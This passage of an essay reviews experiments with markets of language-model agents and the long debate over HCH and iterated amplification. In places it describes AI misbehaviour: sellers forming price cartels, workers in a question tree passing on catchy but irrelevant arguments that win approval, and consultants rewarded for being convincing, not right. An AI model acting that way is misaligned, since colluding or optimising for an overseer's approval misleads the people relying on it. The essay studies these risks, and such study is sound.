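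The cloud result is stronger because even the average run cost 28 per cent less than the rival program's. The economy used 30 episodes and the rival used 300 iterations, though one episode could include more than 20 steps. A group of agents that made the same number of attempts without payments or selection reduced the cost only from $1,035 to $999.

To find out which parts of the economy mattered, Qi and colleagues removed them one at a time on the finance tasks.

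| Version | Average | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Without auctions | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Without copying rich agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| Without rewriting failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Auctions added 4.5 points, less than one question out of 20, while replacing agents added far more. These results therefore support Alchian's point about selection more than Hayek's about prices. In maths, charging ten times the normal rent, cutting the reward to a fifth or quadrupling it reduced the average to between 39.0 and 41.8 per cent.

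In the scientific runs, the economy improved under selection partly by dividing the work less. An "executor", whose job was to carry out the next calculation, started with four general instructions. After five rounds of copying and revision, its descendants had eight, including instructions to count the equations against the unknowns and to put the result back into the original equations. Members of this family took part in nine of the 11 successful training tasks. An early success, on a problem about superconductors, took ten steps and needed agents in five roles, with three separate checks. A later one, on purifying proteins, took three steps and got full marks. Agents for checking and background reading were still available, but they no longer judged themselves necessary because the executor did their work. Some later problems still took ten steps.

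The reward came from outside the economy, from marked answers or a simulator. Wealth and prompts carried over between training tasks, and the system froze both before the test. When an agent went bankrupt during training, the system could also restore everyone else's wealth and run the same task again, which isn't possible for firms. This depends on having many similar tasks with known results. Mathematical proofs are another promising case, since a computer can check them. In *Market Incentivization for Theorem Proving with LLM Agents*, Constantine, Pan and Ganesh describe agents that learn to prove theorems from market profits and losses, but their results are preliminary.

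### Models that misjudge their own chances

Qi and colleagues also let the models choose their own bids, but this worked less well than using fixed bids. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) offer a likely reason in *MarketBench*. They asked six language models to estimate, before trying a task, their chance of success and how much text they would have to process.

A market would be very useful if models could accurately predict which tasks they can solve. Suppose a solved task is worth $20, a cheap model costs $1 and solves 60 per cent of tasks, a strong one costs $5 and solves 90 per cent, and their failures are independent. Always using the strong model yields an average profit of $13 a task, and always running both yields $13.20. With perfect predictions, the cheap model would take the 60 per cent of tasks it can solve, the strong one would take another 36 per cent, and nobody would spend money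 on the remaining 4 per cent. The average profit would rise to $16.80.

Fradkin and Krishnan used 93 real software bugs, each with tests that check whether a fix works. They turned each model's estimates into a break-even bid, then compared the bid with a random price limit between zero and $1.

| Model | Average stated chance | Tasks solved | Auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 28.2% |
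| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 21.6% |

Gemini and GPT-5.2 solved the same share of the tasks, but Gemini won about 16 times as many auctions because the bids depended on each model's stated chance of success. A failure cost $2, so a model that spends 10 cents on an attempt and states a 93 per cent chance of success needs about 26 cents to break even. At a stated chance of 63 per cent it needs $1.33, which is above any possible limit. GPT-5.2 earned less than a cent per task, when it could have earned 39 cents by correctly predicting which tasks it would solve. The models' cost estimates were even less accurate. Gemini typically estimated that it would use 1,801 tokens and used 55,969.

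Hayek's argument assumes that the person on the spot knows something useful. In Smith's experiments, every student had a card with the right number on it, but these models had to estimate their own numbers, and their estimates of their own abilities were poor. Only the two Claude models predicted their results better than a forecast that gave every task the model's average success rate.

Fradkin and Krishnan also ran a live market on 50 of the tasks. The six models bid, a formula picked the winner, and if the winner failed, a different model got one more try. The market solved 29 tasks, while GPT-5.2, working alone with two tries per task, solved 24. This difference could easily be due to chance.

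A follow-up experiment replaced the bidding with a central router, a single model that read the task descriptions and assigned the work. The router solved 27 tasks. The researchers also reran the market, which solved 23, six fewer than in its earlier run under nominally the same conditions. That drop was larger than the four-task gap between the market and the router. Fradkin and Krishnan conclude that the original gain came mainly from having different models available, not from the bidding. When they gave each model a summary of its past success rate and overconfidence, the market solved 28.

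Better tools made a much bigger difference than any of these arrangements. GPT-5.2 solved 37 of the same 50 tasks when it could run the tests and revise its work. In a separate trial with a different setup and twice the time limit, it solved 35 but used 55 times as many tokens as the market.

This was a market only in a loose sense, as Fradkin and Krishnan acknowledge. The operator paid for every attempt, so a model that overestimated its ability wasted the operator's money, not its own. The software tests gave reliable feedback, but the bidders had no record until the researchers wrote one for them.

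### A market, a soloist and a planner

Rohit Krishnan followed this up with a broader comparison in *Why Coase needs Hayek*, on his blog Strange Loop Canon. He wrote 15 tasks, five each in coding, reasoning and synthesis, and tried three ways of organising the work. In the first, a strong model did everything alone. In the second, the strong model planned the work, split it among three workers, and had the result criticised and then revised. In the third, three models bid for the whole task in a market.

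| Arrangement | Average score out of 10 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 7.2 | $1.34 |
| One model | 7.2 | $1.69 |
| Planner with workers | 6.7 | $5.33 |

The single model did best at coding, where it won two of the five tasks and tied a third. Krishnan thinks this is because a programmer has to keep the whole design in mind. The market won one coding task, but in 4 of its 15 coding runs no model took the job. The planner won the task that was easiest to divide, a reorganisation of existing code in which different workers could handle the validation, the discounts and the final assembly.

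The market was strongest in reasoning, where it scored 7.1, against 5.1 for the single model and 5.2 for the planner. Much of this lead came from one probability problem whose answer, 10/33, appeared only in the market's runs. Scoring 10 instead of 0 on one problem would raise the average for a five-task category by two points, which is the entire gap, and the average over all 15 tasks by 0.67, which is more than the planner's deficit. Krishnan acknowledges that the sample is small, and it is too small to rank the three arrangements. The difference in cost is more convincing, since the planner cost four times as much as the market.

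Strange Loop Canon attributes the market's success to second attempts by different models, as in the coding experiment. Such attempts are a reason to use several models, but they don't require prices. The planner's difficulty matters more for question trees. The planner had to find the right subtasks and combine their answers, and a mistake in either step could spoil the result even when every worker did well. A judge scored the answers, and the market kept each model's reputation across the whole run, providing a record of past performance that the bidders in the coding market had lacked.

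### Simulated job markets

Reputation plays a larger part in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026), which simulates a website for freelance work. In each of 100 rounds, a language-model agent either bids for jobs or trains in one skill. Training removes a tenth of the gap between its current level in that skill and perfection. Skills are hidden, but everyone can see reputations, which depend on past performance. The site ranks bidders by a formula that combines reputation and price. For example, an agent with a reputation of 0.6 that asks for half the client's budget ranks slightly above one with a reputation of 0.8 that asks for 90 per cent.

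Eight models competed, along with two simple programs that followed fixed rules. The winner, GPT-OSS-120B, took 15 per cent of the market by asking for only 55 per cent of the budget on the jobs it won. Llama 4 Maverick never trained and finished behind both simple programs. When the site revealed the previous round's winning prices, agents kept undercutting one another's prices and trained less. When it based pay on quality instead of paying a flat fee, they trained more and clients got better work.

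Lasting reputations can also concentrate the market, because one AI agent can do many jobs at once. A few agents took most of the work when there was a single type of job, but the work was spread much more evenly when there were 64 types, each with its own reputation score. No agent did any actual work in the main experiments. The simulation drew the quality of each job from the agent's hidden skill, so these results concern bidding and investment, not whether a market can solve difficult problems. Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built another simulated market for AI labour in *When Agent Markets Arrive*, because they expect the early design choices of real markets to be hard to change later.

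Language models can fail at tasks that random programs manage. Gode and Sunder's random traders needed only one rule, which was never to trade at a loss. The language-model sellers in *Agent Bazaar* (2026) had no such rule and undercut one another until their prices fell below their unit costs. *Agent Bazaar* proposes training agents to avoid this. It also cites a competition in which language models formed price cartels instead.

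Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested agents that trade for real people. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and an agent then bargained for them with other people's agents. Each agent's reward was its owner's satisfaction, which it could only guess at. When comparing two books, the agents agreed with their owner's preference 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about their owners.

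### Bids that improve with practice

The strongest evidence so far for a market of language models comes from Google DeepMind. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) returned to the bucket brigade in October with agents that learn how much to bid. They object that the agents in *Economy of Minds* are not really economic actors, since their bids are fixed and they don't try to earn more. In the DeepMind system, a small neural network bids for each agent and learns from each profit or loss, while the language model that does the work stays the same.

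They built on *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which proved that a chain of auctions can produce the best overall plan with no agent able to gain by changing its own bid. The proof requires every agent to have an exact copy as a rival. In the three-step example, two identical checkers that can each earn $10 would both bid $10, so the solver would receive the full value of its work. But the winning checker would make no profit and so have no reason to take part.

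Having no rivals is worse, because a lone checker could bid one cent instead of $8. The solver could then no longer cover its costs and would go bankrupt, leaving the planner with no buyer. Gemp and colleagues observed this collapse in a simulated chain of translators. When they put several competitors with slightly different costs at every step, money flowed back along the chain again and the agents found the cheapest route. Only two of their four bidding methods worked reliably with two competitors per step, but all of them did with four competitors.

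In a research task called News Market, pairs of agents searched separate collections of Wikipedia articles, medical journals, social media and news, and another agent wrote the answer. The market succeeded on 73.4 per cent of tasks. A single agent succeeded on 48.4 per cent using the same small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and on 78.8 per cent using the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. The market cost about a tenth as much as the larger model and three times as much as the small one alone. It had also practised on such tasks, while the single agents relied on prompts, so some of its lead over the small model may come from practice rather than from dividing the work.

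The result depended heavily on how the agents learned to bid. With PPO, a standard learning method, the market's success rate was 40.0 per cent, lower than that of the small model alone. Competition reduced profits as training went on, and PPO responded to the smaller profits by making the agents bid less when they needed to bid more.

A test on hard maths problems used the same PPO method. Agents bid to write, check or improve a solution, and another agent bid to hand it in, so the work stopped when no further step seemed worth buying. The market solved 74.83 per cent of new problems and a central router solved 72.59 per cent, at a similar cost. In MarketBench a central router had done better than the market, but this test was larger and its bidders were trained. The result suggests that bids can carry useful information once agents have had enough feedback to learn what their work is worth.

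But these markets also had a central model, the "assessor", that saw the whole task. At each step it read the work so far, and its scores fed into the agents' bids. In another test, ten agents each saw one paragraph and had to help answer a question that drew on two of the paragraphs. The market got 85.0 per cent right and a single small model got 84.8. The agents cost less than half as much as the single model, but the assessor raised the market's total cost to eight times the single model's.

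An evaluator supplied the reward at the end of each task, and the bidding networks kept what they had learned. Gemp and colleagues have their agents work strictly one after another, as in Holland's bucket brigade. They contrast this with *Markets, Not Planners*, an August 2026 paper whose agents bid for a task and can subcontract parts of it. Subcontracting makes its market the closest of these to a question tree. The contractors estimate only their own costs, and a single central model estimates what the work is worth.

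## The dispute over recursive question answering, 2016–2026

The AI markets of 2026 depend on someone outside the market who can judge the finished work, but HCH has no such person. Since Paul Christiano defined HCH in 2016, researchers have disagreed about whether most hard questions can be divided among workers who each have little time, and whether anyone should trust the resulting answers.

### Workers who run code they do not understand

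Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published an early and detailed criticism in 2018, *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He had asked Christiano what a big group of small agents would look like before training compressed it into one model. By his account, Christiano described people who live for a single day, pass around one another's phone numbers, and have no idea of the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

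The name refers to a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows only English sits in a room and follows written rules for handling Chinese characters, and people outside receive sensible replies in Chinese. Yudkowsky argues that even if the whole room understands Chinese, the man has no influence over what it says. If the room ordered dinner, he could not make it order his favourite dish. Similarly, honest workers in a question tree might assemble a harmful plan because none of them can see what the plan does.

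Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives without calculating the full table of them. If each worker starts out knowing arithmetic, can learn algebra by the evening, and is then replaced, he did not see how the workers could invent the method, since none of them would understand calculus and no simple metaphor could take its place. A question tree can in principle carry out any computation, so the workers might still arrive at the method by following, step by step, a program that contained the understanding they lacked, much as a dog might be trained to operate a computer. But then the program would determine the result, regardless of the workers' good intentions.

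Christiano replied that he had never assumed a system of well-meaning parts must itself be well-meaning. He thinks systems become harmful through particular kinds of optimization. His plan is to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing any, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning workers could still start a harmful process, and that amplification would then have achieved nothing. So the two men agreed that a lot depends on how much ordinary division of work can accomplish. Christiano suggested looking for simple tasks on which their predictions differed and then running the experiment.

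Yudkowsky also worried about training without outside feedback. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, improved by searching ahead from each position, training a network to predict what the search would find, and then searching again with the better network. The rules of Go determine who wins, which gives the process a clear standard. A different network might choose somewhat better moves when it runs for longer. If its developers train a successor to produce those moves immediately, but never check who wins, the successor will reach the old network's eventual choices sooner, but nothing will correct those choices if they are wrong.

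Christiano accepted that amplification cannot do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He believed that people, even if each had a short time to think, would eventually converge on good enough answers. Yudkowsky was fairly hopeful about a civilisation of long-lived Christianos, but was not sure that people with an IQ of 90 who live for one day would ever invent the wheel.

The argument from markets only partly supports Christiano. Pencil production is some evidence that modest participants can together make something none of them could make alone, but it is no evidence that their intentions carry over to the result. The graphite miner, for example, has no say in what people write with the pencil.

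### The relay experiment

From September to November 2018, Ought tried a human version in which people worked on programming problems in relay. Each player had ten minutes, then handed over code and notes to someone who had not seen the earlier work. According to *Solving math problems by relay*, the groups solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone.

A puzzle from an early proposal for this kind of game illustrates the difficulty. The numbers 41,063,625, 56,623,104 and 66,430,125 are all cubes and all use the same digits. The task is to find the smallest cube that belongs to a set of exactly five cubes with the same digits. Anyone who notices that sorting the digits of all three numbers gives 01234566 has nearly solved it, because a program can sort the digits of every cube and look for a string that appears five times. People could then write parts of the program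 without knowing what it is for, but until someone notices this, there is little work to hand out.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who later joined DeepMind, predicted before anyone had played that a relay would take more than 50 times as long as one person on this puzzle. If one person needs five hours, the relay would need over 250 hours, or more than 1,500 players. He expected the relay to fail unless some player could solve the whole puzzle in a single turn.

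One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending all ten minutes reading it. The work went best when an earlier player had isolated a task that required no knowledge of the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Good subquestions are self-contained in this way, but people seem to have managed to write them only some of the time.

The organiser of the relay thought there was not much to conclude, because the trouble could have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software. This seems right. Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) also explains that the relay software did not require players to work through questions and subquestions, unlike Mosaic, which Ought was building for that purpose. The relay therefore tested iteration more than recursion, and it is weak evidence about HCH either way.

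### Recursion by language models

Language models have since made far larger experiments practical. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves discs between three pegs one at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs it takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, they made separate calls to a language model, giving each call the current position, the previous move and a description of the strategy. They counted the answers as votes and kept making calls until one answer was far enough ahead. The system finished the puzzle without a mistake.

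Voting greatly reduces the chance of error over so many steps. Suppose a single call gets one move in 500 wrong. The chance that it completes a million moves without an error is practically zero. If independent calls vote until one answer leads by three, the chance of choosing a wrong move falls to about one in 124 million, even if all the mistaken calls choose the same wrong move. The chance of any error in the whole puzzle is then below 1 per cent. This calculation assumes that the calls make mistakes independently, but copies of one model tend to share mistakes.

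This result removes the objection that small errors must pile up until a large question tree is useless. It provides much less evidence about dividing up an unfamiliar problem, because the researchers had supplied the strategy and the division into single moves.

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) let the model decide more of how to divide the problem. The system stores a long text outside the model's prompt, and the model writes code to look at parts of it and can send pieces to further model calls. This is a practical version of Ought's pointers. On a test that required comparing pairs of entries scattered through a long text, GPT-5 alone scored below 0.1 per cent and the recursive version scored 58 per cent. The calls in these experiments went only one level deep. A version that could run code but make no further calls also did much better than GPT-5 alone, so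 part of the gain came from handling the text in pieces rather than from recursion.

In both cases it is fairly obvious where to divide the problem, since a puzzle can be split into moves and a text into passages. In Rohit Krishnan's comparison, too, the planner won on the task that was easiest to divide.

### How many problems have to factor

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth started a long online argument with what he called an uncharitable rant. He described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy and said that nobody who had worked at a company with more than a dozen people would expect it to work. He cited Ought's relay as confirmation. A participant had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless and that eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore them and solve the whole problem in a single turn. The player's recollections above are less bleak and include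 some useful handovers.

Wentworth granted that some problems factor, meaning that they split into parts that people can solve separately. He said that production lines, and competitive markets with lots of interchangeable products, correspond to good factorisations of production problems. But he objected that HCH needs much more than this. If researchers want to rely on it to make AI safe, it has to split the problem of AI safety, then all the subproblems, and all of theirs, and one that people cannot split may ruin the result.

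Suppose a project has 100 essential subproblems and each has a 99 per cent chance of splitting well. If these chances are independent, all 100 will split well only 37 per cent of the time. This figure is a little too low, since workers who get stuck can sometimes find a different route. It also matters only to developers who want a question tree to do everything, since those who use other methods for some tasks do not need nearly every problem to split well.

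One commenter objected that groups obviously achieve things that individuals can't, and that among start-ups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator, sale price rose roughly in proportion to the number of employees. Wentworth answered that 100 people can do more in a month than one person because they put in 100 times the hours. HCH, however, requires that nobody does a large share of the work. He also thought that success often leads to hiring rather than the other way round, and noted that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion.

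The commenter then asked whether big companies are by definition working on problems that can be factored, since otherwise they would have no reason to hire. This counts against the strong version of the argument from markets. People see pencils in the shops because pencil-making can be divided among firms. Products that required one mind to hold everything at once may never have appeared. We therefore can't judge from pencils alone how many problems can be divided, just as we can't judge all of Alchian's drivers by the ones who still have petrol.

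Another commenter, who described hardware design, said that ten people can design a better device than any one of them could, but they have to explain things to each other constantly, until they all understand much of the same material. Sometimes the best way to fix a problem with a laser is to change the algorithm, and sometimes the customer does not need what the specification demands. In his view, replacing the ten with 100 people who each spend a tenth of the time would wreck the project. This fits what economists know about complements, since the laser and the algorithm are worth little unless they suit each other, and someone has to know enough about both to tell whether they do.

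### Conflicting interests or missing information

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, thought Wentworth was too quick to apply lessons from human institutions to HCH. Economists explain firms, transaction costs and the harm done by monopolies with models in which people have different interests. Dai argued that without that assumption, most of the inefficiencies would disappear and the existence of large firms would be puzzling. Copies of one person who want the same thing might therefore avoid most of what goes wrong in a bureaucracy.

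Wentworth drew a different conclusion from the same literature. He thought credit assignment limits organisations at least as much as selfishness does. Prices also show people what their choices cost others, which they need to know even when they all share a goal. He had worked at start-ups where about 20 people basically wanted the same thing and still had plenty of coordination problems.

A third participant supported him with the example of a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. Then one housemate, following a proposal by Daniel Filan, suggested a tax. Everyone could do as they liked if they estimated the risk and paid the house $1 for each *microcovid*, a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease.

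The housemates worked out the price by adding up what an infection would cost each of them. For example, if five people each put that cost at $200,000 (an invented figure), one microcovid costs each of them 20 cents and the house $1. Someone who wants to go to a dinner that carries 60 microcovids can then decide whether it is worth $60, without having to tell the others how much she misses her friends or argue with them about how afraid they are. The participant reported that the tax massively reduced the negotiating, even though the housemates had always trusted each other to be honest.

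He saw the same thing at work, where colleagues would name a price for staying late or moving a desk. Occasionally the price was far higher than he expected, and he learned that the request had a drawback he had not thought of.

The house is a good example of a price that informs people who get on well, but the price was set officially, like those of Lange's planning board, rather than discovered by trading. It was only as good as the estimate behind it, and no shortage or surplus would have revealed a mistake in that estimate. A commenter who later checked one household's figures found a total exposure of about 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 microcovids, in roughly a year. He thought the household had probably overestimated the danger at the start, by assuming too high a death rate, and then failed to check.

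Dai did not dispute that prices can convey information. He replied that conflicting interests add a further inefficiency, because each side has a reason to distort the price and some deals that would benefit both never happen. Finding out what others must give up for an action may be slow, detailed work, but HCH has in theory an infinite supply of free labour to do it. Dai was himself sceptical of HCH, but he complained that Wentworth had not explained why shared goals and unlimited free labour would still be insufficient.

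Wentworth said he knew of no mathematics showing that systems with a shared goal would come to use prices internally. Nisan and Segal's theorem, which he and Dai did not discuss, comes close, because it shows that any conversation that always finds the best allocation reveals supporting prices, even when everyone shares a goal. This supports Wentworth on what people have to communicate. It doesn't refute Dai, because the theorem counts messages, and their number doesn't matter if labour is free and unlimited. A tree that someone actually builds has a budget, which complements could quickly exhaust.

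Wentworth had another reply to the argument from cheap labour. If extra coordinators were very useful, companies would already spend most of their money on them, and few do. He admitted that companies might hire too few because coordinators would compete with managers for influence, and because very good ones are expensive. Someone else suggested that copies could devote 90 or 99 per cent of their effort to checking and organising one another. Wentworth objected that HCH would also have to work out how to do this, and that this looked about as hard as the original problem.

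Free labour also can't supply facts that no worker has. A billion copies of one person can't deduce how much the woman in the shared house wants to see her friends, so someone has to ask her or offer her a price.

### What copies can do that employees can't

Shah argued that HCH differs from a human bureaucracy in ways that should make people more hopeful. Typical employees don't care much about their organisation's goals, while the AI system at each point in the tree would just be trying to do its task. Coordination should also be easier. A company with 10,000 employees must teach an elaborate procedure to each of them, but developers who use one model throughout the tree need to train it only once. The trees could also be vastly bigger. If every agent can ask two subquestions, after 100 rounds of iterated amplification the model approximates a bureaucracy of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, or about 10³⁰.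 Shah later added that governments and the public impose rules on large organisations that would probably not apply to a tree.

Wentworth accepted the point about training. He thought that if so much depends on training, proposals should make it central and someone should test it on people now. He did not accept the point about size, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and because anyone can say that a failing method might work at a large enough scale. Shah agreed that a larger group must already do at least slightly better than a smaller one for size to be a reason for hope.

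He was also unsure about the employees, because the system would learn by imitating people, and people unintentionally hide evidence against their own answers. Shah expected a group of copies of himself to do much better than he could alone, as long as they had time to get used to a procedure and adapt it. Wentworth thought a small team of copies of himself would do far better than he does, but that in a large group, most would go unused. He added that most people probably believe an organisation staffed by copies of themselves would avoid the usual failures, and that most of them are probably wrong.

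In much of this exchange, two people report what they can imagine. Shah's most solid point is the advantage in training, because it follows from how software works. But any flaw in the procedure then affects every copy, whereas firms in a market use different methods.

### Markets and HCH compared

The comparison between markets and HCH comes out differently depending on which feature one looks at.

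| | Market for an ordinary good | HCH as Christiano defined it |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Profits, losses and unsold stock | Another worker's opinion of the answer |
| Repetition | Many similar trades | One tree for each question |
| Persistence | Firms keep memory, wealth and reputation | Each copy starts afresh |
| Private knowledge | Traders know things that others don't | All copies start with the same knowledge |
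| Messages | Mostly prices and quantities | Questions, answers and reasons in words |

The gap in feedback seems the most serious. A pencil maker who chooses the wrong glue gets complaints, but a worker who gives a wrong answer about a transit system hears nothing, and neither does the worker above. Ought has considered ways to let a tree of workers interact with the outside world. Looking something up in Wikipedia is simple, because the page hardly changes while the tree is at work. Conversations and experiments are harder, since two workers who use the same equipment may interfere with each other. Ought's solution is a pointer that nobody can copy and that works for only one message. The reply to that message comes with a new pointer.

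A commenter asked Wentworth about a related scheme in which people in a science laboratory consult HCH and can run experiments on many of the subquestions. Wentworth said that being able to run such experiments would make him a lot more optimistic. That is a large concession, but it covers only questions that an experiment can settle soon enough to be useful.

Repetition and persistence are easier to add. In one of Ought's designs, each worker's page stays open after the first answer so that someone else can improve it. Suppose the worker who multiplied 5,019 by 5 in the earlier multiplication had swapped two digits and replied 25,059. The root's answer would be 1,761,309. If a later worker corrects the reply to 25,095, the system marks the page above as out of date, another worker changes 250,590 to 250,950, and the correction moves up until the root's answer becomes 1,761,669. This resembles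 the way a higher price for tin spreads from one user to the next. But a tin user gets the higher bill whether or not anyone was looking for it, while the correction in the tree can't start until somebody notices the swapped digits.

Private knowledge matters less in HCH than in a market, at least for some questions. If all the facts are in a file, the workers can pass pieces of it around and nobody has a reason to hide anything, so Hayek's problem hardly arises. It returns when the facts are in other people's heads. Wentworth gives the example of a business owner and a lawyer who draw up a contract together. The lawyer knows the law, the owner has a rough idea of what he wants, and both are trying to help, but Wentworth expects a worse contract than an owner with legal training would write alone. Neither can tell which parts of their own knowledge the other needs.

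HCH has an advantage over market prices in what its messages can contain. The tin user who filled a warehouse could not tell from the price why tin was scarce, whereas a worker in an HCH tree can ask how long a shortage will last and get a reason along with the answer.

Words can also mislead in ways that a price can't. Wentworth imagines a worker deep in the tree who ignores the question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, then gives an argument. If the argument is catchy, the worker above may pass it on, whether or not it is true. In a tree with a million leaves, if one in a thousand does this, there are 1,000 such messages, and the ones people find hardest to ignore get furthest. Even if nobody is dishonest, the workers would have accidentally set up the kind of search that Christiano hoped to avoid, a search for whatever wins their approval. Shah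 agreed that this could become a major problem but saw no good evidence from real organisations that it is enough to make teams useless.

Ought suggests giving workers a command that turns the whole tree into data they can inspect, so they can look for failures no one could see from a single page. It acknowledges that examining such a large record in small pieces may be as hard as solving a complex problem that way.

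### Simulating the tin market

A defender of HCH might reply that these differences don't matter, because a tree can imitate a market whenever a market would work better. Imitating the market for tin is quite feasible.

Suppose tin has a million users and every worker can ask ten others. The root worker wants to know how much tin the users would buy if the price rose by $10,000 a tonne. It asks ten workers, each responsible for 100,000 users, and each of those asks ten more, until at the sixth level below the root each worker answers for one user. The workers above add up the replies. One pass takes 1 + 10 + 100 + ... + 1,000,000 = 1,111,111 workers.

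If the total is below the supply, the price is too high, and the root asks again about $5,000. If the users then want more than the supply, it tries $7,500. Each pass halves the range that can contain the market-clearing price, so ten passes narrow a range of $20,000 to about $20. The ten passes take about 11 million workers, who would need 2.8 million hours at 15 minutes each. That is a lot for people but may not be for software. The root could instead use a single pass by asking each leaf how much its user would buy at each of 1,000 prices, but every worker would then have to handle much longer messages.

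No worker in this tree knows more than a tiny part of the market, yet together they find the price. The tree is more fragile than the market, because each worker just below the root reports for a tenth of all users. If the users are alike, one of these workers can throw the total off by 9 per cent by dropping a zero, and no single tin buyer has that much influence. Voting of the kind used on the Towers of Hanoi would help with such errors.

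The scheme also assumes that the root worker knows to ask about prices. One who has read some economics will think of it. One who hasn't might ask each user how much tin they need, get a total well above the supply, and order everyone to cut by a fifth. Economists worked out the method over decades, and the tree only carries it out. For a transit system or an unproved theorem, there may be no such method to look up. Halving also works only because there is one good and people buy less of it when the price rises. With several goods that depend on each other, the root would need a better rule, and in an economy like Scarf's the obvious rule makes prices cycle without settling.

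Each copy of Hugh at a leaf also has to know what a tonne of tin is worth to one particular user, and he doesn't. If the root has a file with all the users' costs, somebody has already gathered the dispersed knowledge and nobody needs the tree. If the copies have to ask the users, some users will never have looked for savings and others would rather not say, as the German government found with gas. Users would have a good reason to answer honestly if they then had to buy the amount they named at the final price, since no one among a million users could move the price much by exaggerating, but the tree would then be the auctioneer in a real market.

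A more ambitious tree could simulate the traders as well. Ought's later designs include pointers to agents, which let a worker send follow-up messages to the same simulated colleague. The colleague's notes can include a memory and a bank balance. The root could set up 1,000 simulated consultants who compete to advise a city on its transit system, and let the bad ones go bankrupt. HCH would then have agents that persist and earn reputations, as a market does.

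The root would still have to decide which consultants had given bad advice. If the task were to fix software, the root could run the tests. For the transit system, it would have to rely on Hugh's opinion of the advice, and after many rounds the richest consultants would be the ones Hugh finds most convincing.
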